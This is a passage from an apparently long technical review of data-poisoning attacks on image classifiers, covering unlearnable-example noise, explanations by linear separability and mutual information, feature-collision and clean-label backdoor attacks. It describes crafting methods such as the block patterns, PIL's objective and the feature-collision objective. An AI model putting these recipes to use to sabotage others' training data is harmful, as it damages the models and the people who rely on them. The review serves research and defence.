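The figures show that the model relies on the noise, since it can predict the class from the noise alone. Feng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the model overfits to the noise, but the last column is evidence against memorisation. The noise for the test images was not in the training data, so a classifier that had merely stored the training perturbations should have scored about 10% on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, accuracy dropped by only half a point. On the ImageNet subset it rose, but that test set has only 100 images, so a difference of four points means little.

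Memorisation could account for some of the 5.6-point drop on CIFAR-10, but so could errors by the generator. The generator receives an image but not its label, so it can mark a frog as a frog only if it has learned to recognise frogs. On photographs outside its training set, it will sometimes get the class wrong and produce misleading noise. The classifier would then lose accuracy even if it had learned the marks perfectly.

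Zhu and colleagues repeated the noise-only test with other attacks and got more conclusive results. For each of the five poisons in the earlier table, a ResNet-18 correctly classified at least 99.98% of held-out perturbations without the underlying photographs.

### Accuracy below chance

DeepConfuse's clean accuracy of 0.25% on MNIST is also hard to explain by memorisation. Like the 6% that adversarial perturbations produced on CIFAR-10, it is so far below chance that the mistakes must follow a pattern, and this pattern also holds for handwritten digits that were not in the training data.

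In a second version of the attack, Feng and colleagues chose which errors the victim would make. They trained the generator to make the victim classify each digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. The victim's clean accuracy was 1.48%, and it gave the intended wrong answer on 79.7% of clean test digits, so it had learned a false rule and applied it consistently.

The rule doesn't depend on a neural network's capacity for storing examples either. Feng and colleagues trained two older kinds of classifier on the poisoned digits: a random forest, which takes a vote among 300 decision trees, and a support vector machine, which places a boundary between classes. Both also did badly on clean digits.

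### The case for keeping the word

Sample-wise noise is the best reason to keep using the term memorisation. Each of the 50,000 training images has its own perturbation, so a network could in principle learn 50,000 separate associations. *When Priors Backfire* describes earlier attacks as leading models to "memorize" associations between perturbations and labels.

For some attacks, the perturbations within a class look unrelated. Zhu and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.025 between adversarial perturbations in the same class, well below the 0.12 for error-minimising noise. For autoregressive noise, it was 0.001, about the same as for random noise. If the perturbations have no common pattern, it seems natural to conclude that the network learns each one separately.

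But the network in that case correctly classifies 99.98% of held-out images, whose perturbations it has never seen. Those perturbations must have something in common that cosine similarity doesn't measure. In autoregressive noise, each value depends on its neighbours, and the form of that dependence can identify the class even when no two patterns match value by value. A network that examines small patches of an image can detect this dependence wherever it occurs.

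Noise that a network can only memorise does almost no harm. When the noise was random and different for each image, Fowl and colleagues' ResNet-18 lost only a few points of clean accuracy. Zhu, Miao and colleagues found an even smaller effect, with 94.11% accuracy compared with 94.45% for clean training. The noise had no rule for the networks to find, so they learned from the photographs themselves.

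A poisoned network can still be said to memorise that a certain kind of pattern goes with "frog", in the same ordinary sense that a healthy network learns that antlers go with "deer". Training is supposed to teach associations that hold for 5,000 images, but the one between the pattern and "frog" is no use outside the dataset.

The training curves are another reason to keep the term "overfitting". In some poisoned runs, accuracy on clean data rises for a few epochs and then falls while training accuracy keeps rising, as in textbook illustrations of overfitting. In the textbook case, though, accuracy also falls on held-out data from the same source as the training data, and engineers use that fall to decide when to stop training. By contrast, a poisoned network's accuracy on held-out poisoned images stays close to 100%.

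The model can also be called overfitted if clean photographs are the only distribution that matters. The poisoned dataset is then an extremely unrepresentative sample of photographs, and the model has fitted a peculiarity of that sample. This use of the word is consistent, and the 90-point gap is real, but it suggests the wrong remedies. Engineers treat overfitting with more data, smaller models or penalties on large weights. More data from the same attacker could at best remove the 0.01-point gap between training and poisoned validation.

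The usual precautions against overfitting also fail. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks with a penalty on large weights and with random crops and flips, and a ResNet-18 trained on data with error-minimising noise still ended with close to chance accuracy on clean data. Heavier augmentation can help, but probably because it damages the planted feature. "Shortcut learning" is therefore a more useful description than "overfitting", which is accurate only in the loose sense that the model relies on something peculiar to the training distribution.

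### Useful features and a misleading last layer

*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* used a reweighting test to show that a network can memorise or learn shortcuts and still learn something about the photographs. The test separates the network's last layer from the rest. In a ResNet-18, the earlier layers turn an image into 512 numbers, called its features, and the last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of them. For ten classes, the last layer has only 5,130 of the network's about 11 million adjustable parameters.

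The test trains a ResNet-18 on poisoned images for 60 epochs and saves a copy after each one. It then freezes the earlier layers of each copy, fits a new last layer to 5,000 clean images, and measures clean accuracy. Clean accuracy should be higher if the frozen layers respond to wings, wheels and fur as well as the planted feature, because the new last layer can use those responses to classify clean images.

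Some accuracy comes from the 5,000 clean images alone, so only results well above the 35.97% for random features count as evidence of learning. The table gives the best of the saved copies for each poison:

| Poison used to train the earlier layers | Clean accuracy with a new last layer | Difference from random features |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial perturbations | 69.99% | +34.02 |
| Class-wise random patterns | 66.79% | +30.82 |
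| Autoregressive noise | 58.73% | +22.76 |
| NTGA | 57.12% | +21.15 |
| Sample-wise error-minimising noise | 39.56% | +3.59 |
| Class-wise error-minimising noise | 34.09% | −1.88 |

The network trained on adversarial perturbations ended at 7.96% clean accuracy. Replacing its last layer, which holds less than 0.05% of its parameters, raised that to nearly 70%. The features learned from both adversarial perturbations and NTGA images kept improving throughout the poisoned training.

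With class-wise random patterns and autoregressive noise, the best copies of the network came from early in training. The network learned useful features in the first epochs, and further training on the noise then degraded them. The figures for these two poisons therefore describe the network at its best point in training, and a victim who kept only the final model would recover less.

Error-minimising noise leaves little accuracy to recover at any stage of training. Its results are close enough to those for random features that the choice of network can determine which scores higher. With sample-wise noise, a ViT reached 49.57%, 12 points above an untrained ViT, while GoogLeNet reached 41.08%, seven points below an untrained GoogLeNet. Adversarial perturbations, the poison with the best score on CIFAR-10, also did well on other data. A ResNet-18 trained on SVHN house numbers with these perturbations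 reached 87.06%, compared with 32.05% for random features.

Feng and colleagues had examined features more simply, by plotting the output of their classifier's last hidden layer. Clean test images from different classes were mixed together in the plot, but they had chosen its directions to suit the poisoned images. The clean classes could still differ in directions that the plot left out, and fitting a new last layer is a better way to find such differences.

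Useful features don't rule out memorisation, because networks that memorise can also learn them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes VGG-16 networks trained first on CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on new images. Depending on the settings, the first stage could help or hinder the second, and the harm came from later layers that had become too specialised. The evidence against memorisation is the accuracy on held-out poisoned images. The results with new last layers show that a network with low clean accuracy can still have learned a good deal about the photographs.

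### Starting with useful features

If a poisoned network fails because it never learns useful features, or learns them but weights them wrongly, then poisoning should do less harm to a network that already has good features. *When Priors Backfire* tested networks pretrained on clean ImageNet photographs. After further training on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise, a ResNet-18 reached 61.82% clean accuracy, compared with 84.10% after the same training on unaltered images. A VGG-11 reached 80.90%, compared with 88.39%.

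The benefit came from the pretrained layers. When the experimenters replaced these layers with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time, clean accuracy fell steadily. They also measured how far the parameters moved during training. In a randomly initialised network, the parameters moved much less on poisoned images than on clean ones, which fits the earlier explanation that the gradient shrinks once the network has learned the planted feature. In the pretrained network, the parameters moved about as far on both.

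The two networks have the same design and the same capacity to memorise, and they train on the same kind of poisoned images. Capacity therefore can't explain why one fails completely on clean images while the other gets most of them right. Pretraining also reduces ordinary overfitting, so this result alone can't settle which meaning of "overfitting" applies. It does show that the poisoned images still contain information a network can use.

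However, pretraining is not a reliable defence. Another existing attack left the pretrained ResNet-18 with 23.17% accuracy. *When Priors Backfire* introduces an attack that targets pretrained networks by tying each perturbation to a wrong class. It left the same model with 14.40% accuracy.

### What a validation split can and can't reveal

If all of a victim's validation images come from the poisoned dataset, holding back more of them won't fix the problem. With 10,000 held-out images, the statistical uncertainty in a score of 99.98% is only about 0.01 percentage points, but the score still measures accuracy on poisoned images rather than clean ones. Cross-validation, which repeats the check with a different part of the dataset held back each time, has the same flaw because every part contains the perturbations.

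A victim who compares models by validation score can also choose the wrong one. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments with class-wise random patterns, DenseNet-121 kept far more clean accuracy than ResNet-18. But ResNet-18 scores 100% on poisoned validation images, so DenseNet-121 can at most tie with it.

Medical researchers have run into the same problem without an attacker. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and based its predictions on how common pneumonia was there. Scans held back from the original hospitals would have contained the same tokens, so the failure appeared only on scans from elsewhere.

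A validation split is more informative if the attacker controls only part of the data. In the CIFAR-10 experiment where half the training images were perturbed, clean accuracy was 69.68%. If the network also classified nearly all the perturbed images correctly, its accuracy on a validation set with the same mixture would be about 85%. A victim who knew that accuracy on CIFAR-10 is usually about 95% might become suspicious, but on a new dataset with no earlier results, the victim could attribute the 85% to a harder problem.

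## Whether linear separability explains the effect

A planted feature has to be easy for a network to learn, and the leading explanation for that ease is linear separability. Yu and colleagues argued in 2022 that availability attacks succeed because even a linear classifier could sort their perturbations into the right classes. The argument has two premises: the perturbations of successful attacks are almost linearly separable, and linearly separable perturbations are enough for an attack. Without the second premise, separability could just be a by-product of how attackers compute their noise.

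### Perturbations without photographs

To test the first premise, Yu and colleagues trained two simple models on the perturbations from several CIFAR-10 attacks, without the images themselves. They gave each perturbation the label of the image it was made for.

| Training data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9% | 70.1% |
| DeepConfuse | 100% | 100% |
| NTGA | 100% | 100% |
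| Error-minimising noise | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial perturbations, no target | 91.5% | 99.9% |
| Adversarial perturbations, class-targeted | 100% | 100% |

The attacks have quite different objectives, yet a linear model fits nearly all of their perturbations and only half of the clean images, as measured by training accuracy.

One possible explanation was that the crafting models all used ReLU units. A ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so a network of ReLUs computes a function made of linear pieces. Yu and colleagues replaced the ReLUs with tanh, a smooth function, and recomputed the error-minimising noise and adversarial perturbations. Linear models still fit 92.7% to 100% of them.

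One weakness of the test is that a victim never trains on perturbations alone. In *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, a linear model fit 100% of class-targeted adversarial perturbations but only 62.40% of the images that carried them, not far above the 53.94% for clean images. Variation between photographs evidently masks much of this noise from a linear model, so the images may not be linearly separable even when their perturbations are.

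### Synthetic patterns made in seconds

For the second premise, Yu and colleagues needed perturbations that were separable and had nothing else in common with existing attacks. They generated them without a crafting model and without looking at the photographs:

1. Assign each class a random corner of a cube with many dimensions.
2. For each image, draw a random point near its class's corner. Each class's points form a cloud with its own random shape.
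3. Turn every coordinate of the point into a block of 8 by 8 pixels, put the blocks together, and crop the result to the size of the image.
4. Scale the pattern down and add it to the photograph.

A flat boundary can separate any two clouds if the corners are far enough apart. Each image still gets its own pattern, because no two points in a cloud are the same. The limit applies to the length of the whole pattern, which is at most $\sqrt{3072}\times 6/255\approx 1.30$ on CIFAR-10. A pattern that uses the full 8/255 at every value has a length of 1.74.

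A ResNet-18 trained on these images reached 13.54% clean accuracy, compared with 94.69% without perturbations. The patterns also reduced its accuracy to 9.0% on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on 100 classes of ImageNet. Generating them took less than three seconds, while error-minimising noise and adversarial perturbations for CIFAR-10 each took about an hour on the same machine.

Separability alone was not enough to lower clean accuracy. When Yu and colleagues drew points with one coordinate per pixel value, so that no blocks were needed, clean accuracy stayed high if the victim trained with ordinary random crops and flips. They suggest that blocks help because neighbouring pixels in a natural image also resemble each other. Blocks probably also help because a crop shifts the image by a few pixels. An 8-pixel block still mostly overlaps its old position after such a shift, but a pattern that changes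 at every pixel no longer lines up with itself.

Some attacks work without blocks. The class-wise coin-flip patterns described earlier also change at every pixel, yet they reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on clean data to about chance despite crops and flips. All 5,000 images of a class carry the same pattern, which may make it easier to recognise when shifted. The second premise holds only for separable patterns that the victim network can still detect after preprocessing.

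### Moving the noise to other images

If linear separability were the whole explanation, shuffling the perturbations among images of the same class shouldn't matter. Ren, Xu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Transferable Unlearnable Examples*. With the synthetic patterns, shuffling hardly changed clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which went from 14.07% to 13.59%. With error-minimising noise, shuffling raised clean accuracy from 15.88% to 30.74% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.59% to 21.63% on CIFAR-100.

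Shuffling the error-minimising noise leaves it exactly as separable, because the perturbations and their labels stay the same. Part of the noise's effect must therefore depend on the match between each perturbation and its particular photograph. Most of the effect remains after shuffling, though, since 30.74% is still far below the accuracy of a network trained on clean data.

Ren and colleagues also trained networks by contrastive learning, in which a network learns features by matching altered copies of the same image, without seeing labels. Error-minimising noise lowered accuracy by 79 points in ordinary training but by only 0.2 points in contrastive learning, and the synthetic patterns had similarly little effect. Both kinds of noise are useful to a network mainly because they predict labels, so it makes sense that they do little harm when training doesn't use labels.

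### Building the poison with a linear classifier

Perturbation-Induced Linearization (PIL), which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, comes closer to the methods of existing attacks. It optimises its noise as they do, but the crafting model is only a linear classifier. Liu and colleagues first train this classifier $f$ on clean images. Then they hold it fixed and look for the perturbation $\delta_i$ that minimises

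$$\lambda\,\ell\big(f(\delta_i), y_i\big) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x_i-\delta_i),\,\text{uniform}\big)$$

within the usual budget of 8/255. The first term is small when the classifier can predict the label from the perturbation alone. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and is small when the classifier gives all ten classes about the same probability. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.9, so most of the effort goes into the first term.

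The attacker then subtracts the perturbation and releases $x_i-\delta_i$. For a picture of a frog, $\delta_i$ is a faint pattern that the linear classifier associates with frogs, and subtracting it leaves an image for which this classifier favors no class. A new network can still learn the label from the change, because every frog image in the training set is now missing the same kind of pattern.

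| Dataset | Clean training | PIL |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.64% | 15.94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.11% | 12.77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.70% | 2.11% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 66.00% | 2.26% |

These are clean accuracies for a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations took about 40 seconds to compute, compared with 27 minutes for error-minimising noise. In the shuffling test described earlier, the network classified images by the perturbation instead of the picture 96.36% of the time. An attacker therefore doesn't need a deep model to plant a feature that a deep victim model will rely on.

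PIL provides slightly weaker evidence that separability is sufficient than the synthetic patterns do, because its second term also weakens the natural features that a linear model uses. The synthetic patterns produce the effect without weakening those features.

The same test gave a surprising result for robust error-minimising noise, whose crafting model undergoes adversarial training. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports that a linear model can fit 100% of this noise, and the attack works on a ResNet-18. But when Liu and colleagues moved the perturbations to other images, the network predicted the noise's class only about 18% of the time. The ResNet-18 seems to need the original photograph as well as the perturbation, so a successful linear fit does not prove that a deep network uses the same pattern.

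Liu and colleagues go further and propose that unlearnable examples in general work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. As evidence, they used the fast gradient sign method, an attack that works best on models that are roughly linear near each image. It changes every pixel value once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raises the loss. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with half the images poisoned, by eight different methods, and compared them with a network trained on the clean half alone. When the attack changed pixel values by one brightness step, the poisoned networks lost 9.6 to 25.4 percentage points more accuracy than the clean network.

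The result fits the earlier finding that poisoned networks respond almost linearly to blended images, but another explanation is that a network that relies on faint patterns should be easy to fool with other faint patterns, whether or not it is linear. Autoregressive noise caused one of the largest extra losses, at 25.15 points, even though a linear model separates that noise poorly.

### Autoregressive noise

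Autoregressive noise is the main counterexample to the first premise. Sandoval-Segura and others introduced it in 2022, and like the synthetic patterns it needs no crafting model. The generator fills the edges of an image with random numbers and then computes every other value from its neighbours. With a window of three by three values, the rule for a class $y$ is

$$\delta_{r,c} = \sum_{\substack{0\le i,j\le 2\\(i,j)\ne(0,0)}} \beta^{(y)}_{i,j}\,\delta_{r-i,\,c-j}$$

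where $r$ and $c$ are the row and column. Each new value is a weighted sum of the eight values above it and to its left. The weights $\beta^{(y)}$ are the same for every image of a class and differ between classes. Because the edges are random, two frogs get patterns that look unrelated, although both patterns follow the frog rule.

A linear classifier has trouble with such noise because it gives each position in the image a fixed weight. Reversing the sign of every value in a pattern therefore reverses the pattern's contribution to every class score. If a pattern raises the score for "frog", the reversed pattern lowers it by the same amount. Both patterns follow the same rule and are equally likely, so the average contribution is zero for all classes.

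Convolutional networks, such as ResNet-18, are well suited to the task. Their layers apply small filters, each a grid of weights, at every position of an image. A filter with the eight frog weights, and −1 at the position of the value they predict, gives exactly zero everywhere on frog noise and generally a nonzero value on truck noise. A three by three filter fits in 900 positions in a 32 by 32 image, so a network can add up 900 small pieces of evidence in each colour channel. The photograph underneath also affects the filter's output, but it does not follow the rule for its class.

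*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reported that a linear model trained on this noise reached 39.58% training accuracy, compared with 53.88% for one trained on clean images. Even 39.58% probably includes some memorisation, because the model had 30,720 weights for 50,000 perturbations. As in the earlier comparison of linear models, adding the noise to the photographs didn't improve the linear fit, yet a ResNet-18 trained on the altered photographs failed on clean data.

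So linear separability is not necessary. But the counterexample, autoregressive noise, still plants a feature, and a convolutional network with only two layers can separate it. In Liu and colleagues' test with shuffled perturbations, a ResNet-18 followed autoregressive noise 99.52% of the time, more often than it followed PIL. *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* suggests that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

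Patterns that are simple for one kind of network to learn can be useless to another. Zhu, Miao and colleagues trained several networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and measured their accuracy on clean ones. A fully connected network has a separate weight for each input to each unit, rather than small filters that slide across the image.

| Victim model | Clean training | Error-minimising | Adversarial | Autoregressive |
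|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, fully connected | 56.15% | 32.50% | 55.78% | 56.75% |
| Three layers, fully connected | 62.12% | 28.54% | 61.03% | 62.02% |
| LeNet-5 | 80.68% | 26.30% | 31.38% | 73.33% |
| ResNet-18 | 94.45% | 24.17% | 11.21% | 17.41% |
| ViT-B | 90.92% | 27.35% | 24.21% | 24.16% |

Autoregressive noise did not harm the fully connected networks. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network from the 1990s, lost only seven points, perhaps because its first layer has just six filters, fewer than the number of classes. ViT-B applies the same weights to every patch of an image, as a convolutional network does, though it isn't convolutional in the usual sense.

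In the earlier *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, however, a two-layer network fit 96.75% of images with autoregressive noise, which suggests that such a network can detect the noise under some training settings. The table gives only clean accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the two-layer network tested there fit the noise as well.

### Mutual information

Zhu, Miao and colleagues proposed a replacement for the linear account in March 2026. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one random quantity tells you about another. For two quantities $Z$ and $Z'$, it is

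$$I(Z,Z') = \int p(z,z')\,\log\frac{p(z,z')}{p(z)\,p(z')}\,dz\,dz'$$

If the two are independent, the fraction is always 1 and the mutual information is zero. Here $Z$ is the victim network's features for a clean image, the output of all its layers except the last, and $Z'$ is its features for the poisoned version. High mutual information means we can still infer a lot about the original frog's features from the poisoned frog's features.

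Mutual information is hard to estimate for lists of hundreds of numbers. Zhu, Miao and colleagues therefore reduced the features to single numbers along 2,000 random directions, estimated the mutual information from histograms, and averaged the results over directions and classes. Three other estimators gave different values but similar trends.

The table combines these estimates for a ResNet-18 with their linear fits, which are training accuracies. "Stable" error-minimising noise is another variant designed to withstand adversarial training. The game-theoretic attack is based on modelling poisoning as a game between attacker and victim, and the transferable attack is Ren and colleagues' method, which explicitly optimises the noise for linear separability.

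| Training data | Clean accuracy | Mutual information | Linear fit, noise alone | Linear fit, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 94.45% | 0.7122 | – | 47.99% |
| Sample-wise random noise | 94.11% | 0.6747 | – | – |
| Error-minimising | 24.17% | 0.6400 | 99.32% | 99.37% |
| NTGA | 23.11% | 0.6126 | 99.94% | 95.02% |
| Robust error-minimising | 22.94% | 0.6290 | 92.97% | 81.46% |
| Autoregressive | 17.41% | 0.5622 | 42.09% | 48.13% |
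| Stable error-minimising | 14.78% | 0.5747 | 96.66% | 83.01% |
| Game-theoretic | 12.04% | 0.5895 | 98.92% | 99.63% |
| Transferable | 11.25% | 0.6094 | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial | 11.21% | 0.5871 | 86.53% | 56.96% |
| MI-UE | 9.95% | 0.4969 | 99.89% | 99.91% |

Zhu, Miao and colleagues designed the MI-UE attack to lower mutual information. Every attack lowers it more than random noise does. Across the ten kinds of noise, the fall in mutual information and the fall in clean accuracy have a Spearman correlation of 0.78, where 1 would mean that both rank the kinds of noise in the same order. The correlation between linear separability and the fall in clean accuracy is only 0.03 when separability is measured by the fit to the noise alone and 0.28 when it is measured by the fit to the images.

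The comparison favours mutual information more than it should. Its correlation of 0.78 includes random noise, which comes last in both rankings, while the other two figures cover only the nine attacks. Over those nine, the correlation for mutual information is 0.70, and it falls to 0.57 without MI-UE, which was built to score well on this measure.

Ranking successful attacks is also a poor test of whether separability makes an attack work. All nine attacks bring a ResNet-18's accuracy below 25%, and a linear model fits the noise from seven of them with at least 92.97% accuracy. The ranking therefore gives the difference between 99.89% and 99.94% as much weight as the difference between autoregressive noise and everything else. The linear fits also vary between studies. For NTGA images, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* reports 31.48%, while Zhu, Miao and colleagues report 95.02%.

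Linear separability predicts the harm to a simpler network much better. Ranking the nine attacks by how much they harm the two-layer fully connected network, instead of the ResNet-18, gives a correlation of 0.72 with the linear fit to the images. This makes sense if each network relies on the patterns that are easiest for it to learn, since a two-layer network is limited to patterns not much more complex than linear ones, while a ResNet-18 can use many others.

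### Cause or restatement

The main difficulty with mutual information is that Zhu, Miao and colleagues measured it on the victim's own features, after poisoned training. Suppose a network has learned to rely on the noise and ignore the frog. Its features for the poisoned image will mostly reflect the noise, which is absent from the clean image, so the mutual information between the two sets of features will be low. The measurement may therefore only redescribe the failure, without explaining why training led to it.

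Their theory doesn't settle the question either. They prove, under assumptions about the shape of the feature distributions, that

$$R_{\text{clean}} \le R_{\text{poisoned}} - 4I(Z,Z') + 4H(Y) + \tfrac12 d$$

where each $R$ is an error rate, $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, and $d$ is a measure of the distance between clean and poisoned features. Lower mutual information raises this upper limit on clean error. A higher limit allows more errors but doesn't cause them. With ten equally common classes, $4H(Y)$ is about 9.2, and the estimated mutual information of about 0.7 would reduce that by less than 3. An error rate can never exceed 1, so a limit above 6 rules nothing out. (The estimates use random directions and could be well below the full mutual information, so this is only a rough check.)

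An experiment by Zhu, Miao and colleagues gives better evidence of a causal role. They added a penalty on mutual information while computing error-minimising noise. Mutual information fell from 0.6400 to 0.5336, and the victim's clean accuracy fell from 24.17% to 15.62%. The same change to adversarial perturbations lowered clean accuracy from 11.21% to 10.01%.

However, lowering mutual information can also strengthen the planted feature. MI-UE makes the features of poisoned images more alike within each class and less alike between classes. That would make the label easier to predict, and a linear model does fit 99.91% of the resulting images. So the shortcut explanation would also predict the attack's success.

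Under adversarial training, mutual information was 0.0731 lower with error-minimising noise than with clean images, about the same as the 0.0722 reduction in ordinary training. But clean accuracy fell by only 0.53 points, compared with 70.28 in ordinary training. The loss of accuracy that accompanies a given fall in mutual information evidently depends on how the network is trained.

The measure is more useful for showing how the damage depends on depth. Four attacks, including MI-UE, lowered mutual information by 0.037 to 0.038 in a linear model, where the perturbation budget limits any change, and by 0.072 to 0.215 in a ResNet-18. MI-UE lowered clean accuracy by only 2.53 points in the linear model but by 84.50 points in the ResNet-18, so the size of the drop depends heavily on how a network processes the pixels.

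### Making the classes overlap

All the attacks so far add something that makes the label easier to predict. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, set out to do the opposite. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,1-\max_c\, p(y=c\mid x)\,\big]$$

The Bayes error is above zero if some inputs could belong to more than one class. Raising it means making the classes overlap more, so that even an ideal classifier would have to guess on some images.

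Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimate them from neighbouring images. For each image, they average the labels of the other images, giving more weight to similar ones. If frogs make up 70% of the weight for a frog image, that image contributes 0.3 to the estimated error. Similarity depends on the distance between the images' ResNet-18 features. The attack then adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the average estimated error, keeping the perturbation within 8/255.

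On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453, and clean accuracy fell from 95.12% to 28.12%. Zhang, Sun and colleagues report no training accuracy, so we can't tell from their results whether the poisoned images were easier or harder to fit.

Overlapping classes should make the poisoned images harder to learn. If the Bayes error were 0.2453, no classifier could be right on more than about 75% of new poisoned images. A large network could still reach 100% training accuracy, but it would have to memorise the ambiguous examples, which takes longer, as it does with random labels. If the classes overlap, we should therefore see slower fitting and a poisoned validation accuracy of at most about 75%, whereas an easy planted feature should give fast fitting and almost 100%.

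The attack may not create this kind of overlap. The perturbations are small enough that a person can still recognise the frog, so people can classify nearly all the images correctly, and the true Bayes error must be much lower than 0.2453. The attack instead raises the overlap between classes in the features of one particular ResNet-18. Adversarial perturbations also push images towards other classes in a network's features, yet a new network fits those images almost perfectly. The Bayes-error attack could plant a feature in the same way.

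The effect of Zhang, Sun and colleagues' perturbations on mixed data suggests a mechanism other than linear separability. A ResNet-18 trained on only the clean half of CIFAR-10 reached 91.16% accuracy. Adding the other half with error-minimising noise gave 92.51%, so those images were nearly useless but harmless. Adding it with their own perturbations instead gave 69.68%, so these images interfered with what the network learned from the clean ones. An easy feature that appears only on poisoned images shouldn't do that, because the network can use it where it is present and still learn from the rest. Measuring accuracy on poisoned validation images would be a simple way to decide between the two explanations.

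### Accounting for both accuracies

Linear separability explains well why training accuracy rises in simple models. If the poisoned images are separable, a linear model can fit them all. Autoregressive noise isn't separable, and it doesn't improve a linear model's fit. For a deep network, separability helps explain why training is fast, but it can't explain most of the loss of clean accuracy. With MI-UE, a linear model fits 99.91% of the training images but loses less than three points on clean data. The large losses occur in networks that have to learn their own features and stop receiving much gradient once they have learned the noise.

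Mutual information tracks the drop in clean accuracy and how that drop grows with depth, but it doesn't explain the rise in training accuracy. In the bound above, the error on poisoned data is a separate term, which Zhu, Miao and colleagues assume is small because the network was trained on such data. The Bayes-error account also addresses only the drop in clean accuracy, and it predicts that training should become harder.

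A broader version of Yu and colleagues' explanation can account for both changes in accuracy. Training accuracy rises, or rises sooner, because the perturbation predicts the label and is easy for the victim network to learn. Clean accuracy falls because the network learns the perturbation before it has learned enough about the photographs. This version covers autoregressive noise, which a ResNet-18 learns easily but a linear model can barely use.

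The broader version risks becoming circular if "easy" just means that the attack worked. To test it, researchers need to measure ease without using clean accuracy, for example by how quickly the victim's training loss falls or how well a small network of the same type can fit the noise. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' comparison of 25 poisons by learning speed, described earlier, is the closest test, and it gives the idea some support.

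## Clean-label attacks that do not show the effect

Correct labels alone do not make a training set easier to fit. If both changes in accuracy come from an easily learned feature that predicts the label on nearly every training image, a clean-label attack that plants no such feature should barely change accuracy on either the training data or clean data. Targeted attacks, triggers and partly poisoned datasets are good tests of this because they alter only some of the images or plant something other than such a feature.

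### Feature collisions

Shafahi and colleagues wanted a network to misclassify one chosen image, the target, without altering that image. Suppose the target $t$ is a photograph of an airplane and the attacker wants the network to call it a frog. The attacker takes a photograph of a frog, $b$, and looks for the image

$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x)-f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x-b\|_2^2$$

where $f(x)$ is the list of features that the network passes to its last layer. The first term pulls the image towards the airplane's features, and the second keeps its pixels close to the frog's. The result looks like a frog and has the label "frog", but the last layer can barely tell it from the airplane. This is called a feature collision.

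If the victim then retrains the last layer with $p$ in the training set, the boundary between the classes has to move until $p$ is on the frog side. The airplane has almost the same features, so it tends to end up there too.

Shafahi and colleagues tested a clean-label attack on a pretrained Inception network, retraining only its last layer to tell dogs from fish. The training set had 1,801 images, one of them poisoned. In 1,099 runs, each with a different target image, the network misclassified the target every time. Accuracy on the test images fell from 99.5% by an average of only 0.2 percentage points, and by 0.4 at most. Training accuracy could not rise because the last layer, which has more weights (2,048) than there were training images, fitted every training image in every run.

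The single poison turned the model's decision boundary by 23 degrees on average. Accuracy survived, probably because a boundary in 2,048 dimensions can turn a long way in directions along which ordinary photographs hardly vary.

One poisoned image was not enough when the victim trained all the layers. In a small version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10, the early layers adjusted until the poisoned frog's features were back among those of other frogs, while the target airplane's features stayed among those of other airplanes. Fitting the training data therefore worked against this attack, whereas it helps attacks that use error-minimising noise. Shafahi and colleagues needed about 50 poisons, each made from a different photograph and blended with a copy of the target at up to 30% opacity. With a bird as the target and dogs as the poisons, the attack succeeded about 60% of the time. Fifty images are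 0.1% of CIFAR-10, and the network already had 100% training accuracy without them.

### MetaPoison's training curves

In MetaPoison, the targeted attack whose training curves came up earlier, the attacker keeps 24 crafting models at different stages of training and simulates two training steps on each. The attacker then adjusts the poisons so that those steps push the target towards the wrong class, without aiming directly for a collision.

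The experimenters trained 72 networks at each of three levels of poisoning: none, 0.5% and 5% (about 2,500) of the training images. The poisons were pictures of dogs, and the target was one photograph of a bird. The training curves matched across the three levels, and so did the validation curves, which levelled off at about 80% even with 5% poison.

Only the loss on the target bird differed. The measure used is positive when the network classifies the bird correctly and negative when it classifies it as a dog. This measure rose to around 12 without poison and fell to around −6 with 5% poison. With 0.5% poison it stayed near zero, so the attack worked on some networks and failed on others. A victim wouldn't see this difference without knowing which bird the attacker had chosen.

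Even when MetaPoison was adapted to lower overall accuracy by causing errors on test images in general, poisoning 1% or 5% of the training images raised the error rate by only a few percentage points. A small share of altered images gives an attacker little influence over the whole test set.

### Triggers that the model has to need

A backdoor attack adds a feature that predicts a label, but usually to few images. In the original version, the attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and changes their labels to a target class. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry tried this attack on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, adding the pattern only to images already in the target class. The attack mostly failed, and even with the pattern on a quarter of the class's images, it made the network choose the target class more than half the time for only one of the ten classes.

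The gradient from an image shrinks once the network fits it. Here the network can fit the image using the airplane's wings, so little gradient remains for learning the pattern.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the wings less useful. They tried two methods, and in both they added the pattern afterwards:

- They used a generative network, which produces images from lists of numbers, to blend each picture part of the way towards another class.
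- They added adversarial perturbations, computed on a separate model, so that the picture's features pointed to the wrong class.

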